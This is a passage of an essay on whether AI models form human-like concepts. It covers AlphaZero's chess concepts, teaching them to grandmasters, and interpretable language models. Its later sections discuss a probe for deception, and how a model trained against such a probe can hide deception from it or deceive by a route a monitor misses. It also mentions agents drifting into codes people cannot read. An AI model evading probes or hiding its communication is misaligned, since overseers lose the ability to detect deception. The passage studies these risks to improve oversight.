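A network of ten units that can each be on or off has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Each set of these states is a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. There are only about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so nearly all the properties lack a description of that length. If a network had infinitely many possible states, some properties would have no finite description.

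But the same is true of ten light switches, which use no concepts, so the count doesn't show that a system uses indescribable ones. Almost all the properties in the count are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the argument concerns possible properties and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

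The argument has a further weakness. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description, and a real network is a finite program. Any distinction the network computes therefore has a description, namely the part of the program that computes it. No such network could use a property that has no finite description. The argument leaves open whether a given feature has a description shorter than the model's weights, which fill 16 gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The same question about short and faithful translations arises in ontology identification.

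Their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program, because the three share some structure more specific than "an expectation that turns out wrong". They suggest looking for features that researchers can locate repeatedly but cannot label consistently, and that change the model's behaviour when altered. A neuron that mixes cats and cars could meet all three criteria. Researchers would therefore have to rule out that a feature combines several ordinary concepts before concluding that it has no human counterpart.

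Image classifiers can use distinctions that people don't make. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that each still looked like one category but contained patterns, invisible to people, that indicated another. They labelled each photograph with the category the patterns indicated. Networks trained on these photographs classified ordinary ones well, so the patterns carry information about the categories even though people don't use them to recognise objects. People can still understand what kind of thing the patterns are, so human eyesight may be more of an obstacle here than human thought.

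Pierucci and colleagues usefully distinguish identifying a feature from interpreting it. If a pattern of activity regularly precedes an attempt to delete files, a monitor can raise an alarm when it appears, even if no one can name the pattern. But this only works for patterns whose consequences researchers have already observed. A name would help them predict what the pattern might lead to in new circumstances.

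### Learning the model's concepts

People may be able to learn an unfamiliar concept. The group 3, 8, 13, 18 looks arbitrary until someone explains that each number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In a comment on the essay about his views, Olah wrote that the Go-playing program AlphaGo must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and took the falling part of his curve to mean that the effort would keep growing. He added that even ordinary image networks had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

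Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position* that people and machines have different concepts and that existing words are not enough to understand AI. They propose new words that people and machines can share, some for human concepts that people want to teach machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

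These examples show that a new word can give people better control of a model, but because people already had the ideas of length and variety, they don't show that a word can teach people a machine's concept. The human evidence suggests that a word alone may not be enough, since nobody used Keren Madora's new Pirahã number words when Frank and colleagues asked for totals. People might likewise need practice as well as a name to learn a machine's concept.

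*Constituting What Counts*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a division of labour instead of a shared vocabulary. People would specify which lasting things there are, and the machine would infer the processes that involve them. In the vault, for instance, the owner would specify the diamond and the AI would work out what was happening to it. The paper gives people this role because they are accountable for the result, and it doesn't claim that machines couldn't do it. The proposal would keep the AI's reasoning tied to things people care about, but someone would still have to check that the AI was tracking the diamond and not a piece of glass.

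### Chess concepts in a program that never saw a human game

The best test outside number comes from AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind gave the rules of chess and trained only on games against itself. It became stronger than any human player. Training on human games therefore can't explain any similarity between its concepts and those of chess players.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They took concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose formulas score features such as king safety and threats, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They trained the probes on about 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. The probes at least partly recovered many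 of the concepts. Most became readable quite suddenly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero's estimates of who would win also came to roughly reflect the values people give the pieces, such as nine pawns for a queen.

This is good evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without human examples. It doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts, because McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. People also supplied the rules, which determine what a queen can do and therefore largely determine what it is worth.

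Some of the results resemble Olah's curve. The probe for Stockfish's threat score became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as AlphaZero improved further. AlphaZero may have moved beyond the human concept of a threat, or only beyond Stockfish's simplified formula for it. Most of the concepts were also fully readable by layer 10 of the network's 20. When McGrath and colleagues broke the later layers' activity into components without labels, they could not explain most of the components. One would expect this if the probes had covered only the part of the network that people already had words for.

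Different training runs of AlphaZero also produced different preferences. In one well-known opening, people consider two replies by Black about equally good. Two runs put 89% and 93% of their initial preference on one reply, while two others put 86% and 89% on the other. Systems that learn the same game in the same way can therefore prefer different moves when neither is clearly better.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

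Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They did this in several steps:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in the activations that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, using as few units as possible.
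3. They tested whether each direction was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions exemplifying the concept studied some of them, and the researchers checked whether it improved on others.
4. They kept only directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried about four new puzzles per concept. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

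| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated to the same square. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues say the individual ideas were familiar but the way AlphaZero combined them was new.

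The longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently did not learn. It involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero doesn't share the rules of thumb that people learn early, such as bringing the king to safety quickly. AlphaZero and the grandmaster may both have had the concepts of space, material and king safety but weighted them differently.

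The experiment is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the average is much less certain than they suggest. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to expect surprising moves. The earlier version of AlphaZero improved less when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no such control condition. A second group of grandmasters studying random AlphaZero positions would show whether the particular concepts mattered.

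The selection of concepts also limits what the result implies. The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves about 17 of every 1,000. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas, or ideas that applied to a single position. But the experiment provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since the researchers chose ones that another learner had already picked up. They also defined "novel" narrowly, by how AlphaZero represents human games rather than by what grandmasters know.

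The result does partly answer another of Filan's complaints, that Go players had learned a great deal from watching programs play but nothing, to his knowledge, from examining the programs' internals. In chess, researchers used a program's internals to choose what to teach, and the lessons seem to have helped. But the students were among the best players in the world, and people who supervise an AI system may not be as expert in its work.

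### Training a model to use human concepts

Developers could also make a match more likely by training for it. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An automatic system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model learned to predict the labels along with the text. It is designed so that each prediction is a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and from parts of its activity that have no label.

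Madsen and colleagues found that larger versions of their models predicted the labels more accurately and relied more on the labelled concepts, while the loss in performance stayed small. This goes against the idea that larger models must become harder to interpret, at least when developers train them to be interpretable. It is not evidence that an ordinary model would form the same concepts, because these models were trained to predict the labels.

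The labels also came from a machine, so a closer fit to them is a closer fit to human concepts only if people would apply the labels in the same way. A tag for a passage's topic may miss distinctions a model needs for its calculations, such as the last digit of a sum. The size of the unlabelled contributions measures how much of a prediction the human vocabulary doesn't account for, which few other methods can measure.

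### What to check before trusting a feature

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a model's activations that separates deceptive statements from honest ones. Several checks would help to decide whether to treat it as the model's concept of deception:

1. Test it on cases that separate deception from its usual companions, such as honest mistakes, misleading truths and fiction. If it responds to honest mistakes as strongly as to lies, it probably represents falsehood.
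2. Look at what activates it most strongly in a large sample of ordinary text, without choosing the examples by topic. This would expose a feature that also responds to something unrelated.
3. Change it and predict the result in advance. A push of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect, and unrelated abilities should survive. An orderly arrangement of activations is not enough, since some models had a good number line and still answered at chance.
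4. Find it again from different examples. Braun's results suggest that the new direction may differ from the old one, so the researcher should compare what the two directions do in new cases as well as the angle between them.
5. Remove it and see whether the model can still deceive. If it can, the model has some other route to the same behaviour, and a monitor that watches only this feature will miss it.

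The first check matters most for safety. It is also the hardest to complete, because the researcher can only write cases that people have thought of. One way to test the researcher's methods is the "auditing game" that evhub describes. One person secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another person then has to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone, without seeing the network's mistakes. This tests whether the tools can find something the investigator wasn't looking for, although a person still invented the fault.

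### Training that would weaken the match

Training a model mainly on human text strongly favors human concepts, because the text is full of them. This effect weakens as more of the training rewards only results. AlphaZero is the extreme case. Many human concepts still appeared in it, but it was learning a game whose rules people had written. Data from instruments unlike human senses, such as the electronic noses that Pierucci and colleagues mention, would give a model distinctions that people have few words for.

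Training AI agents together is a more immediate concern. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents rewarded for cooperating developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that started with human language drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for completing a task. Communication can also change agents' internal representations, so that partners come to emphasise the same distinctions. The agents in these experiments were much simpler than current language models, and extra training to keep the language natural reduced the drift.

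Training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool carries a different risk. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming less deceptive or by representing deception in a way the probe can't detect. The probe's score would improve in both cases, so developers need a test that had no influence on the training. They should also repeat the five checks afterwards, since a direction that once tracked deception may no longer do so.
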